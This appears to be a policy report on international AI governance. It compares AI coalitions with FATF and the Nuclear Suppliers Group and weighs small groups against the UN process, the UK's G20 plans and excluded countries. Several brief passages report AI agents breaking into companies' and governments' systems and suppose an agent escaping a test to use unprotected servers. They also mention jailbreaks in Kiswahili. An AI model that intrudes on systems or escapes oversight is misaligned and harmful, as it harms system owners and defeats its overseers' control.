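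FATF thus has something close to Nordhaus's penalty, and it costs the members little because a large bank loses hardly any income when it drops clients in a small economy. Cutting off a large economy would be much more expensive, so the same method would probably work less well against the United States or China.

The countries on FATF's lists can object that they must follow rules they did not write, and that the governments that wrote the rules also decide who has broken them. None of the 15 jurisdictions on FATF's first blacklist, published in 2000, was a member at the time. The nine countries that it added, removed or warned in June and October 2026 are not on its list of members either.

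FATF applies its rules to its own members. South Africa was on the grey list until October 2025, according to FATF (2025), and the current round of evaluations began with Belgium and Malaysia. But South Africa, unlike Namibia, had its own seat at the meetings where governments set the standards and discussed its case.

FATF has begun to give outsiders more of a voice, though its members still make the decisions. FATF reports that Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended meetings as guests. A new advisory group of the regional bodies' chairs first met in June 2026. These changes came more than three decades after FATF was created, by which time its standards already applied nearly everywhere.

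### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Several exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. The members agree on which nuclear goods to control and the conditions for selling them. Their guidelines are non-binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

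Unlike FATF, the group works alongside a near-universal treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept international inspections. Since 1992, the suppliers have required any country buying reactors, fuel or similar goods to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, except for the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. The suppliers thus use their control of exports to support a rule that almost every state has accepted.

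They have not applied it evenly. A treaty gives a small group a rule to enforce, but it does not stop the members from making exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008, under American pressure, the suppliers exempted India, which has never joined the treaty. Many developing countries also complain that the suppliers restrict peaceful technology that the treaty entitles them to.

No comparable treaty covers frontier AI. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue make no rules, so a group of countries that set conditions on AI chip sales would be enforcing its own terms. The members of Pax Silica have the most obvious means of doing this, but their aim is to protect their technology, and they have set no safety conditions for buyers. AI is also harder to withhold than nuclear equipment, because anyone can copy an open model's weights in hours, while a reactor takes years to build and is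 difficult to hide.

### What the AI groups have and lack

| Condition | FATF | Nuclear Suppliers Group | AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states that control the activity belong | Mostly; Russia is suspended | Yes | The United States and China are together only in summit declarations and their own channel |
| The rules are precise enough to check | Yes | Yes | For parts of model testing, but not for how much danger to allow |
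| Somebody checks compliance | Governments evaluate each other | Inspectors check buyers under the treaty | No |
| Staying out or breaking the rules is costly | Yes, through banks and investors | Yes, through export licences | No |

The AI groups meet one of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club, which is that each member should benefit from taking part. The Network's members get shared testing methods, and developing countries in WAICO can expect training and access to technology. Members therefore have little reason to leave, but they also have not had to give up much. The United States, for example, has stayed in the Network but did not take part in two of its three joint exercises.

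Under Barrett's stricter test, a treaty must attract many countries, require them to change what they do substantially, and get them to comply, all at the same time. When he was writing, the UN's climate convention had nearly every state as a member and perfect compliance, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The New Delhi declaration's 89 countries can likewise comply easily, because it does not require them to restrain any AI model.

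The AI groups' most serious weakness is the lack of a penalty. Control over access to their markets gives governments outside the United States and China one possible source of pressure. If the EU, Britain, Japan and other large buyers admitted only frontier models that had passed a common test, the penalty would fall directly on developers, whatever their own governments thought. Taking the test would probably cost a company that wants to sell worldwide less than losing those sales. The developers that signed the Paris Declaration have already promised to comply with standards that national authorities set.

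Such a rule would hurt the countries that imposed it. Their businesses depend on American models, so barring one would leave them with a weaker product and, unlike a tariff, would bring in no revenue. The United States could respond by restricting access to its models, as it did on national security grounds in June 2026. The threat to bar a model would be more believable if many countries made it together and had good alternatives. Even then, a market rule would not cover models that a company is still training or using only internally.

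## Do the small groups support the UN process or compete with it?

The small groups could support the UN process because they do work it cannot do, such as testing models, but little of that work has reached the UN so far. Some governments prefer small groups because they do not want the UN to make decisions about AI, and the American government says so openly.

### The case that they support it

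Ten testing institutes can run the same test, find out why their scores differ and write a better procedure. Delegations from 163 countries cannot do that, but they could adopt the procedure once it works. They could also adopt a definition of an AI incident or a standard form for company reports that a small group had developed.

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, wants experts and small groups of countries to develop solutions first and governments to spread them later at large gatherings. Its paper *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls this approach "splintering to scale" and suggests that Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland could champion these efforts. It also warns that small meetings can reproduce the power imbalances that hold back AI governance elsewhere.

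In *The Future of Multilateralism*, a speech at Oxford, former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) argues that the United States, Russia and China are all trying to revise the international order, so it falls to middle powers to keep cooperation going. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, which have considerable resources but much less influence than the United States or China. Hague wants them to reform existing institutions, including the UN, and also build new "plurilateral" networks.

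Some governments of the Global South also expect the two levels to work together. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, presented it as a universal forum meant to connect existing initiatives, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Costa Rica proposed at the Dialogue that countries make their approaches to AI compatible at a basic level by 2027. Under both ideas, the smaller groups would continue.

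Regional organisations are also part of this argument. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) presents Cambridge research on regional forums that represent 62 percent of the world's economy. The researchers found that these forums take a flexible approach to AI safety and adapt it to local needs. The 62 percent figure measures the size of the economies, not how well the forums' rules work.

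### What has reached the UN so far

The UN and the small groups have exchanged people and invitations more than texts. In Geneva, the Dialogue's organisers set aside 90 minutes for existing governance initiatives and their "complementarities", according to the programme published by eTrade for all. The closing plenary, also 90 minutes, was called "Dialogue of Dialogues". The UN Development Programme belongs to the Partners Community of the G7's Hiroshima process, and Guterres attended WAICO's launch.

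Governments have not yet adopted a small group's test method or code through the Dialogue, which had no text to adopt at its first session. Such work spreads slowly. The OECD published a definition of an AI incident in 2024, yet Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common definition in September 2026. A universal body therefore needs a way to examine and endorse existing work, or governments will keep asking for things that already exist.

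Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's discussion of safe and secure AI, thinks governments already have much of what they need and writes that the roadmap is "already in our hands" (*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, 2026). This may be true of evaluation methods and incident reporting, but not of limits on dangerous capabilities.

### The case that they compete

For small foreign ministries, the first effect of this competition is a crowded calendar. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes roughly six weeks in which the G7 met in Evian and the UN held its Dialogue and two other large meetings in Geneva, while China prepared for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A government with two digital policy officials cannot prepare properly for all of these, but the United States, China and the EU can, so more meetings tend to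 increase their advantage.

Competition for money is harder to prove. The Scientific Panel and the Dialogue have to work within the UN's existing resources, while Britain put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services in its latest budget. But the Network has no budget of its own, and a government that closed its testing institute would not necessarily give the savings to the UN.

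The more serious criticism is that powerful states can choose their forum. The United States works through the Network and Pax Silica but opposes global governance of AI at the UN. China supports a UN framework and is also building WAICO. Each government prefers a forum where it expects to do well. Countries with less choice then have to follow rules from several forums or wait for the major powers to agree on one.

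UN officials argue that small groups leave other countries unheard. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Dialogue that AI was too consequential for a few to shape it, Xinhua reported. The G7's code is an example of what worries him, because its supporters in the Friends Group had no vote on it. The code is voluntary, and the UN is legally free to write a different one, but companies that have organised their reporting around the G7's questions will resist a second set.

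The clearest evidence of rivalry is a draft State Department letter, described in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Reuters reported on the draft on 14 August but could not establish whether the department ever sent it. The letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity. It says that signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment and that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The original Pax Silica declaration had 24 signatories by September, more than twice as many as the San Francisco text of November.

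The rule's likely target was WAICO. Kazakhstan, one of its founding members, had also signed up to Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings notes that its wording could cover initiatives unrelated to China. If the United States applied the rule broadly, it could object to an ally helping build the UN-backed institution that the Call proposes. Most of the small groups overlap with the UN without asking members to choose between them, so such a rule would be a new kind of competition.

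In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, call the Dialogue "a rare opportunity" at a time when chances for international cooperation are shrinking rapidly.

### Two scientific reports with the same chair

The International AI Safety Report and the Scientific Panel overlap more than any other pair of efforts. Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio now also co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa.

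| | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2024 and 2025 |
| Mandate | Assess evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage them | Assess evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| Authors | About 100 experts | 40 members |
| Role of governments | About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2025 edition | The General Assembly appoints the members |
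| Publication | May 2024 (interim), January 2025, February 2026 | July 2026; brief on AI agents in September 2026 |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Governments have a limited role in both the International AI Safety Report and the Panel. The advisers they nominated could comment on drafts of the report, but the writers kept control of the content, as the Panel's members do. The main difference is whom the scientists answer to. All UN member states can question the Panel's Co-Chairs at briefings, while a country that did not nominate an adviser has no comparable access to the report's writers.

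The Panel's findings are also close to those of the International AI Safety Report. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the report's 2025 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Malicious use includes help with biological weapons, malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, and systemic risks include dependence on a few AI providers. The 2025 edition also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The Panel reached much the same conclusion 18 months later.

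The Panel's preliminary report gives more space than the International AI Safety Report to how governments and companies govern AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and many of them company policies. The Panel also reported that robust ways to evaluate AI agents are lacking, that AI-generated child abuse material is spreading and that AI infrastructure harms the environment. The International AI Safety Report had already covered the last two points, so the Panel's wider mandate has added less new material than one might expect.

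Because Bengio has both roles, he knows what the experts have already reviewed. The Panel can build on that work, and governments are less likely to receive contradictory advice. But when both bodies warn about loss of control, a sceptical government should not count this as two fully independent opinions. Bengio also founded LawZero, which signed the Paris Declaration. The Panel's rules on disclosing interests are therefore important, and so is having a Co-Chair from another field.

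Chatham House has argued that venues led by scientists reduce political tension and build trust between rival countries. So far, this has not worked on the US government, which did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Moving the work to the UN is unlikely to make the US more receptive, but it could make the findings more acceptable to countries that saw Bletchley as a rich countries' project. That is probably the best reason to have the Panel.

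Two reports on frontier AI each year are still more than governments need. The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it could use the International AI Safety Report as its technical basis and spend more of its time on subjects the report covers less well. This would also mean less work for the experts, many of whom have other jobs.

### Proposals for linking the levels

In the most developed proposal, the "Dialogue of Dialogues" that came out of Geneva, smaller coalitions would work on particular problems and share the results through a UN partnerships hub. The hub would not regulate anyone. Chatham House expects such coalitions to prevent gridlock, because a few countries could move ahead without waiting for everyone.

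Chatham House describes two useful kinds of coalition. In a compute coalition, countries share computing resources and expertise. Brazil's AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. In a regulatory coalition, governments, companies, researchers and civil society agree on a practical standard, such as one for detecting deepfakes, which other countries can adopt if it works.

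Costa Rica's proposal would give the coalitions a concrete first task. "Minimum viable interoperability" means that countries keep their own rules but make them similar enough to compare. Chatham House lists five parts, and small groups have already done some work on each:

- shared terminology, including the OECD's definition of an AI incident
- comparable risk classifications, such as the three categories in the International AI Safety Report
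- consistent documentation, for which the G7's reporting form is a model
- incident reporting systems that work together, which the Paris signatories have begun to discuss
- methods for evaluating models in several languages, which the Network has tested in ten

This is the most practical link that anyone has proposed, since a government can adopt a common form without giving up any authority. A developer in a poorer country would also gain, because it could show compliance to several regulators without paying for a new certificate each time. But 2027 is very close, and the Dialogue meets only once that year.

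Chatham House is too generous in likening the arrangement to the UN's climate panel, its civil aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The aviation agency sets standards that states must follow or formally opt out of, and the Dialogue has nothing like that power. Chatham House is more realistic elsewhere in the piece, conceding that the plan cannot bind the United States or China or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO.

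The plan also needs someone to run it, and Chatham House suggests the UN's technology office. It also wants the Dialogue to keep meeting alongside the ITU's conferences to save money. A new Secretary-General could neglect the Dialogue but could not abolish it, because the General Assembly created it. The Center on International Cooperation proposes that the new Co-Chairs use the Panel's work to decide what governments should discuss in May. That would cost nothing and would at least connect the UN's Panel and Dialogue.

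### Middle powers

Middle powers have a strong reason to coordinate because they depend on models they do not control. The danger became clear to them in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models worldwide in response to a US government order. According to Brookings, the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out until the government lifted the controls.

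A Brookings plan would have Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool resources and work that require scale, including computing power, large training runs and testing, while each country decides how to use the results. They would work within Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's, and outside it when they need their own capacity. The plan could cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. It focuses on AI for industry, robotics and critical infrastructure, so it would do more for these countries' independence than for the safety of frontier models. Shared testing is the part most relevant to safety.

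Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Britain has a testing institute, channels to the American and Chinese governments, and links with many poorer countries through the Commonwealth. But a coalition of middle powers would not include the United States or China, which host most frontier developers.

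### Britain's plan for the G20

At the General Assembly in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to lead to common principles and standards that would provide "transparency and access", as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported in Danish. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

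The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Counting the members of both unions, it represents about half of the UN's 193 member states, at least indirectly, which is far more than the G7 does. Its members include the United States, China, India and Russia. The four hosts before the United States were Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa. *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, credits these four countries with moving development to the centre of the agenda. It urges Britain to protect that progress and find terms that Washington can defend and the Global South can accept.

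On 30 November, Burnham gave the plan a name and more content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on four guardrails:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
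- AI serves useful purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham announced this the day after the British AI Security Institute wrote to warn him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute said it was highly uncertain about this. In the parliamentary session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would go well beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in Paris.

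Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, doubted that the laboratories would accept such principles, because Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's review. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, though it is easier for a company to say this than to give an outsider access to its offices and systems.

The British institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). The Foreign Office told Parliament in a written answer on 27 November that it would set out its full priorities after the Miami summit. The summit in Manchester follows in November 2027 (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

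The United States is the most immediate obstacle. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. This does not rule out the Manchester Compact, because existing national institutes could do the testing and companies could report incidents to existing agencies. Independent checks will be the hardest guardrail to agree on, because someone needs the authority to require them.

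Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. But in November 2025, G20 leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration that included language on responsible AI, even though the United States boycotted the meeting. *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, a commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes this as a sign that cooperation "cannot wait for universal participation".

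Krasodomski's view is more convincing for frontier AI. Governments can agree on general principles without the United States, but they can't promise experts access to OpenAI and Anthropic without either the companies' consent or American law. Hague is even more demanding about technologies with military uses, arguing that states should consider only agreements with tough inspection because weaker ones restrict honest states while others cheat.

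Britain did not say in its announcement how the Manchester Compact would relate to the Panel or the Dialogue. This is a problem because the Dialogue meets in May 2027 and the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact that September, two months before the Manchester summit. If Britain wants the rest of the UN's members to influence its standards, it will have to show them a draft by the spring.

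### Whether agreement needs a crisis

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that wide agreement might come only after a disaster. They think the United States gains little from an international agreement that constrains its companies, because it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. They expect that better summits will not change either position, but that a crisis might, because governments would then see inaction as worse than cooperation.

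They support this with history. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks and a new board to monitor financial stability. They cite COVID-19 as a warning because governments' responses were disjointed. They conclude that governments respond best to a crisis when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place. They recommend preparing with draft treaties, agreed red lines, back channels between rivals and formal crisis powers for testing institutes.

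The events since March support part of this argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' and governments' systems, leaders signed two declarations, and the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel much like the back channels in the paper. Governments moved faster than they had in the previous three years. But they accepted no binding limits, so either these incidents were too small or a crisis changes less than the theory predicts. The US position at the Security Council, taken while the incidents were still news, suggests that some governments will respond to a crisis by trusting their own institutions more.

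If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, small groups help the UN most by preparing things governments may suddenly want, such as a tested evaluation method or a working list of contacts. But the countries that had prepared would also have the most influence over the rules, and the others would have little time to object.

### Each group by three tests

A group is more useful to the UN process if it lets outsiders join, publishes its results and reports to a UN body.

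| Group | Can outsiders join? | Are its results public? | Does it report to a UN body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Often; the host invites, and countries can endorse later | Yes | No |
| The Network | No admission rules; no new members by July 2026 | Joint tests and guidance are; results from national tests are at each member's discretion | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Only as supporters without a vote on the code | Yes, company reports appear in full | No |
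| Call for Control | Yes, leaders can still sign | The text is; it has no programme of work | No, but it asks UN members to explore a new institution |
| Paris Declaration | Unclear; three governments joined within a day | Promised for non-sensitive findings | No |
| WAICO | Yes, if its Council approves | Nothing to publish yet | No, but its treaty promotes "convergence" with the UN process |
| Pax Silica | Only partners of the United States | The declarations are | No |
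| US–China channel | No | No plans announced | No |

None of the groups reports to a UN body. For now, it matters more whether they publish their work, because the Panel can use anything public without permission. By that standard, the Network and the Hiroshima process are the most useful to the UN, although neither lets new countries take part as equals. WAICO has the most open membership of the standing organisations but has not yet produced anything the UN could use.

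Pax Silica and the US–China channel do worst, though the channel's secrecy is partly justified, because the two governments would soon stop sending each other warnings if they published every one. They could still tell the UN how many incidents they had discussed and of what kind, which would help the Panel spot patterns.

Regular reporting would take little effort for the other groups as well. The Network's members could send a yearly summary of their tests before the Panel writes its annual report. WAICO's Council has not yet adopted its rules of procedure, so its members could write reporting to the Dialogue into them.

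## Countries that belong to none of the groups

In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and that only seven countries took part in all of them. By November 2026, about 115 countries were outside the Network, WAICO and both autumn declarations, though many of them were not among the 118 counted in 2024.

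### The count of 2024

The advisory body chose these seven initiatives:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

A country counted as a participant if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, had joined the drafting group. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough. In a footnote, the UN lists three texts it left out: UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Leaving them out was reasonable because practically every state supported them. Including them would have left almost no country absent, and readers could have learned nothing from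 the count about who gets into smaller groups.

The figure of seven countries taking part in all seven initiatives deserves much less weight than the figure of 118. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could take part in all of them, however open the other six were.

The method also gave equal weight to every kind of participation it counted. Nigeria and Rwanda were removed from the list of absent countries for signing the Bletchley Declaration, which counted as much as the two years other governments spent negotiating a treaty. Purely regional work was excluded, so a country that helped write the African Union's AI strategy could still appear absent. The advisory body was also arguing for a larger UN role, which gave it a reason to choose a measure that made the alternatives look exclusive.

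A UN press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, went further, warning that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". The count is fair evidence that most governments had no say in these seven initiatives, but it does not measure AI's effects on their citizens.

### A new count

None of the seven initiatives is newer than May 2024, so the count is best read as a baseline. An updated count can start with the Network, whose members cover the EU's 27 countries and eight others. It can then add the 20 countries on the Call's first list, as published by the President of Finland, the nine governments that the Dutch government lists as Paris signatories, and the 37 WAICO founders whose names are public, leaving out any country already counted.

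| Group | Countries it adds | Total inside | Total outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | 8 non-EU countries and the 27 EU members | 35 | 158 |
| Call for Control | Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 43 | 150 |
| Paris Declaration | Sierra Leone | 44 | 149 |
| WAICO | 34 founders (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa already counted) | 78 | 115 |

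The true figure could be 113 or 114, because WAICO has a 38th founding member and the Call gained at least one more country after its first day. The treatment of the EU affects the figure more. Eighteen EU members count as belonging to a group only because the EU belongs to the Network. Under the advisory body's stricter rule they would not count, and 133 countries would belong to none of the groups.

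The 115 countries include 40 of the UN's 54 African members, 28 of its 33 members in Latin America and the Caribbean, and every Pacific member except Australia. About 3.6 billion people live in these countries, roughly two-fifths of them in India.

Which countries count as outsiders depends on the choice of groups. India is outside all four, although it hosted the New Delhi summit and belongs to Pax Silica. Chile and Israel, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists with India among the Seoul signatories, are also outside all four, as is Switzerland, the host of the next summit. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* puts that group at 14 countries when Norway joined. Adding Pax Silica would bring in at least India, Israel, the Philippines and Qatar, leaving at most 111 countries outside. Including the New Delhi declaration, which 89 countries support, would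 cut the number to about 100 or fewer. But the declaration required almost nothing of its signatories and did not mention frontier AI, which is a good reason to leave it out.

The 75 countries that the advisory body treated as participants can be reconstructed as the Council of Europe's 46 members, the 11 other OECD members at the time and 18 further countries, mostly from the G20 and the Bletchley list. On that reconstruction, 30 of the 118 countries absent from the older initiatives have since joined at least one of the four newer groups, which leaves 88 outside all eleven initiatives and groups. Of the 30, 28 joined WAICO, and the other two are Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Another 27 countries took part in the older initiatives but are in none of the newer groups, among them Mexico, New Zealand and Nigeria.

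China has therefore done far more than the Western-led groups to bring in governments that had no part in the earlier initiatives. Including them could help frontier safety, but it mostly hasn't yet, because WAICO's work is mainly about access to AI.

### Signing a text and having a say in it

The 78 countries in at least one group had very unequal influence. Norway and Finland organised the Call and France organised the Paris Declaration. The other signatories may have asked for changes, but the organisers have not published who asked for what. Twenty-six EU members have no institute of their own in the Network and rely on the European Commission's AI Office, which represents them indirectly but capably.

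A government that signs late can still gain influence if the group continues to make decisions. The eight countries that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July accepted a finished text, but each will have a vote in the Council once it has ratified the agreement and the agreement is in force. Governments that endorse the Call today have no decisions to vote on.

The ITU wrote in 2025 that a few countries dominate agenda-setting and that over 100 have "no meaningful voice in AI governance". The number probably comes from the 2024 count, in which case it measures signatures rather than influence. The ITU also credits India and the African Union with actively helping to shape the outcome of the 2025 Paris summit. India co-hosted the summit, which suggests that organising an event is one of the surer ways to influence its text.

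### Why so many countries are outside

Lack of interest in AI explains little of why these countries belong to none of the groups. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 speakers raised AI in the UN General Debate of September 2026. Even if all 78 countries that belong to at least one group were among them, close to 50 speakers came from outside the groups.

Some governments never had the chance to join. The Paris Declaration's organisers, for example, published no application procedure. The Call is open to any leader, so since September, at least, no government has been kept out by the lack of an invitation.

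To take part in the Network, a government needs an office with its own technical staff, and setting one up is harder than getting an invitation. Computing power is another barrier. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A government can rent capacity abroad, and the Network's guidance on small budgets would help it spend the money well. But it would still need people who can design tests and interpret the results, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many governments employ them.

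These countries also have few diplomats. Brookings writes that the UN convened all 193 member states for the Global Dialogue, but its Co-Chairs recorded delegations from 163, so at least 30 members missed the one AI meeting designed for all of them. Travel costs may partly explain these absences. The May 2027 session in New York will be a rough test, because nearly all small states have a permanent mission there and usually find it easier to attend meetings there than in Geneva. If the same countries are absent again, travel costs were not the main problem.

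Other states stay out by choice. Chatham House argues that the United States and China avoid enforceable agreements. India may be staying out for similar reasons, since its diplomatic service and software industry would have allowed it to join at least one of the four groups.

For a smaller country, waiting can also be sensible. The draft American letter about "duplicative" initiatives suggests that a government could one day lose its place in Pax Silica by joining WAICO. A finance ministry that wants both American chips and Chinese training courses might reasonably prefer to sign nothing for now. Governments that abstain for this reason are counted together with those that have too few staff, but they need a different remedy, because training courses will not persuade a government that is avoiding a choice between two powers.

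### Kenya in the Network

Kenya, the Network's only African member, has mainly gained evidence about its own languages and risks. It learned how poorly safeguards held up against jailbreaks in Kiswahili, which an English benchmark would not have shown. Kenyan staff also practised designing tests by writing fraud tasks for the exercise on agents.

Kenya's influence on the Network's methods is harder to judge. The point about languages and cultures in the consensus that UK AISI published suits Kenya very well, but it also suits Japan, South Korea, France and Singapore, and Singapore led both multilingual efforts. Kenya led neither strand of the agent exercise, and none of the three national papers published in Seoul came from there.

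So Kenya has contributed to the Network's exercises more than it has shaped their methods. Taking part still seems worth the effort, because Kenya's evaluators gain skills even when others decide the methods. Those skills could also be useful in WAICO, for example if its members ever want a common safety test for the models they buy. Kenya is the only founding member of WAICO that has taken part in the Network's exercises.

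### Sierra Leone in the Paris Declaration

Sierra Leone joined more quickly, as one of the three governments that appeared on the Paris list only on the second day. Without the Paris Declaration, it would be the 116th country outside all the groups.

President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone called for stronger cooperation on frontier AI security and demanded a greater African voice in global governance, according to his office's *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. He was the only African leader among the nine government signatories, and his demand suggests that he did not think signing was enough.

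In a passage that fits his position, the declaration's signatories recognise that the Network can help to make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". The available evidence is not enough to credit Sierra Leone with this passage, because the Call had already included a similar request in September.

Sierra Leone's practical gains from the declaration are modest. If the signatories build their public repository of test results, Sierra Leone can use it, but so can Liberia and everyone else. The declaration does not give Sierra Leone a place in the Network, a budget or a named partner institute. It gives the government weak grounds to ask the other signatories for news of a serious incident. In return, Sierra Leone has to offer whistleblowers a secure channel. The country has no frontier developer, so few people there will have much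 to report about how a model was trained, but a worker at a bank or ministry might notice a dangerous failure in a model already in use.

Kenya's case is the better model for a government that wants to know whether an AI system is safe to buy, but it is much harder to copy because it requires staff every year.

### What absence costs

Uppsala University (2026) describes the choice facing states that have no frontier AI of their own. If they adopt foreign systems, they depend on the states that control those systems and are exposed to restrictions on service, loss of access to the best capabilities, and data theft. They also give up control over how the systems are built and what values they contain. If they limit their use of AI instead, they risk falling permanently behind, economically and militarily.

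Joining a small group on AI safety would not remove this dilemma. When Anthropic suspended two models worldwide in June 2026, Network members such as Japan and Britain lost access like everyone else. The Uppsala memo proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. That might work for Europe and a few partners. Most of the 115 countries have too little of these resources to be sought after as partners. They would still depend on outside suppliers, but having three to choose from instead of two would put them in a somewhat stronger position.

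*Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, warns that the rapid expansion of AI could concentrate power in a few countries and companies. Small groups of governments can add to this concentration, because a government that was absent when others agreed on a test will still encounter it later, as a condition in a contract or a setting in software it has bought, when it will be expensive to change.

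How much the absence of these countries affects everyone else's safety depends on the task. Almost none of the 115 host a frontier developer, so an agreement to restrain development could work largely without them. Their absence matters more for tests and warnings.

For the two multilingual testing exercises, the institutes chose languages that their own people could check. Neither exercise included Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese, which together have well over a billion speakers. Anyone anywhere can exploit a weakness in an untested language by typing a request in it or having a machine translate one. Several of the 115 countries have native speakers who could find such weaknesses before criminals do.

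A similar gap affects warnings. An AI agent that escapes from a test can use any badly protected server it can reach, and people in the country that hosts the server may be the first to notice something odd. If nobody there knows which foreign office to call, the developer's government may not learn of it for days. Most of the 115 countries would rarely have useful information, but reporting it would take little effort once they had somewhere to send it.

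### Money and regional seats

The General Assembly did not create the global fund the advisory body had proposed, but Guterres has kept asking for one. In New Delhi in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

Other announcements vary widely in size. During the Bletchley summit, Britain and its partners presented an £80 million programme, with named funders, on AI for development, mainly in Africa. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali backed the idea of a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and charitable money. Like Guterres's figure, the $60 billion is a target.

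Very little public information exists on how much of this money has arrived, so adding the sums together or treating any of them as spent would be a mistake. Most of the money is meant for using AI. A small safety institute would need far less. If a team of ten evaluators cost $2 million a year, a generous guess for most of the countries concerned, Guterres's $3 billion would pay for a team in each of the 115 countries for 13 years. Finding enough people to hire would be harder than finding the money, at least at first.

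China presents capacity-building as the main part of its offer. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for urgent action on the "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power", so that countries of the Global South benefit equally. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the conference in Shanghai. However, the statement is the host's summary and does not commit China or anyone else to a specific amount of funding.

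A regional seat could be the easiest remedy. The EU's seat in the Network represents 18 countries that belong to none of the other three groups and have no institute of their own in the Network. If the African Union joined on the same terms, it would represent the 40 African countries now outside, and the number of countries in none of the groups would fall from 115 to 75. There is precedent for this, since the African Union already sits in the G20 and its Commission signed the 2025 Paris summit statement, as The Brussels Times reported.

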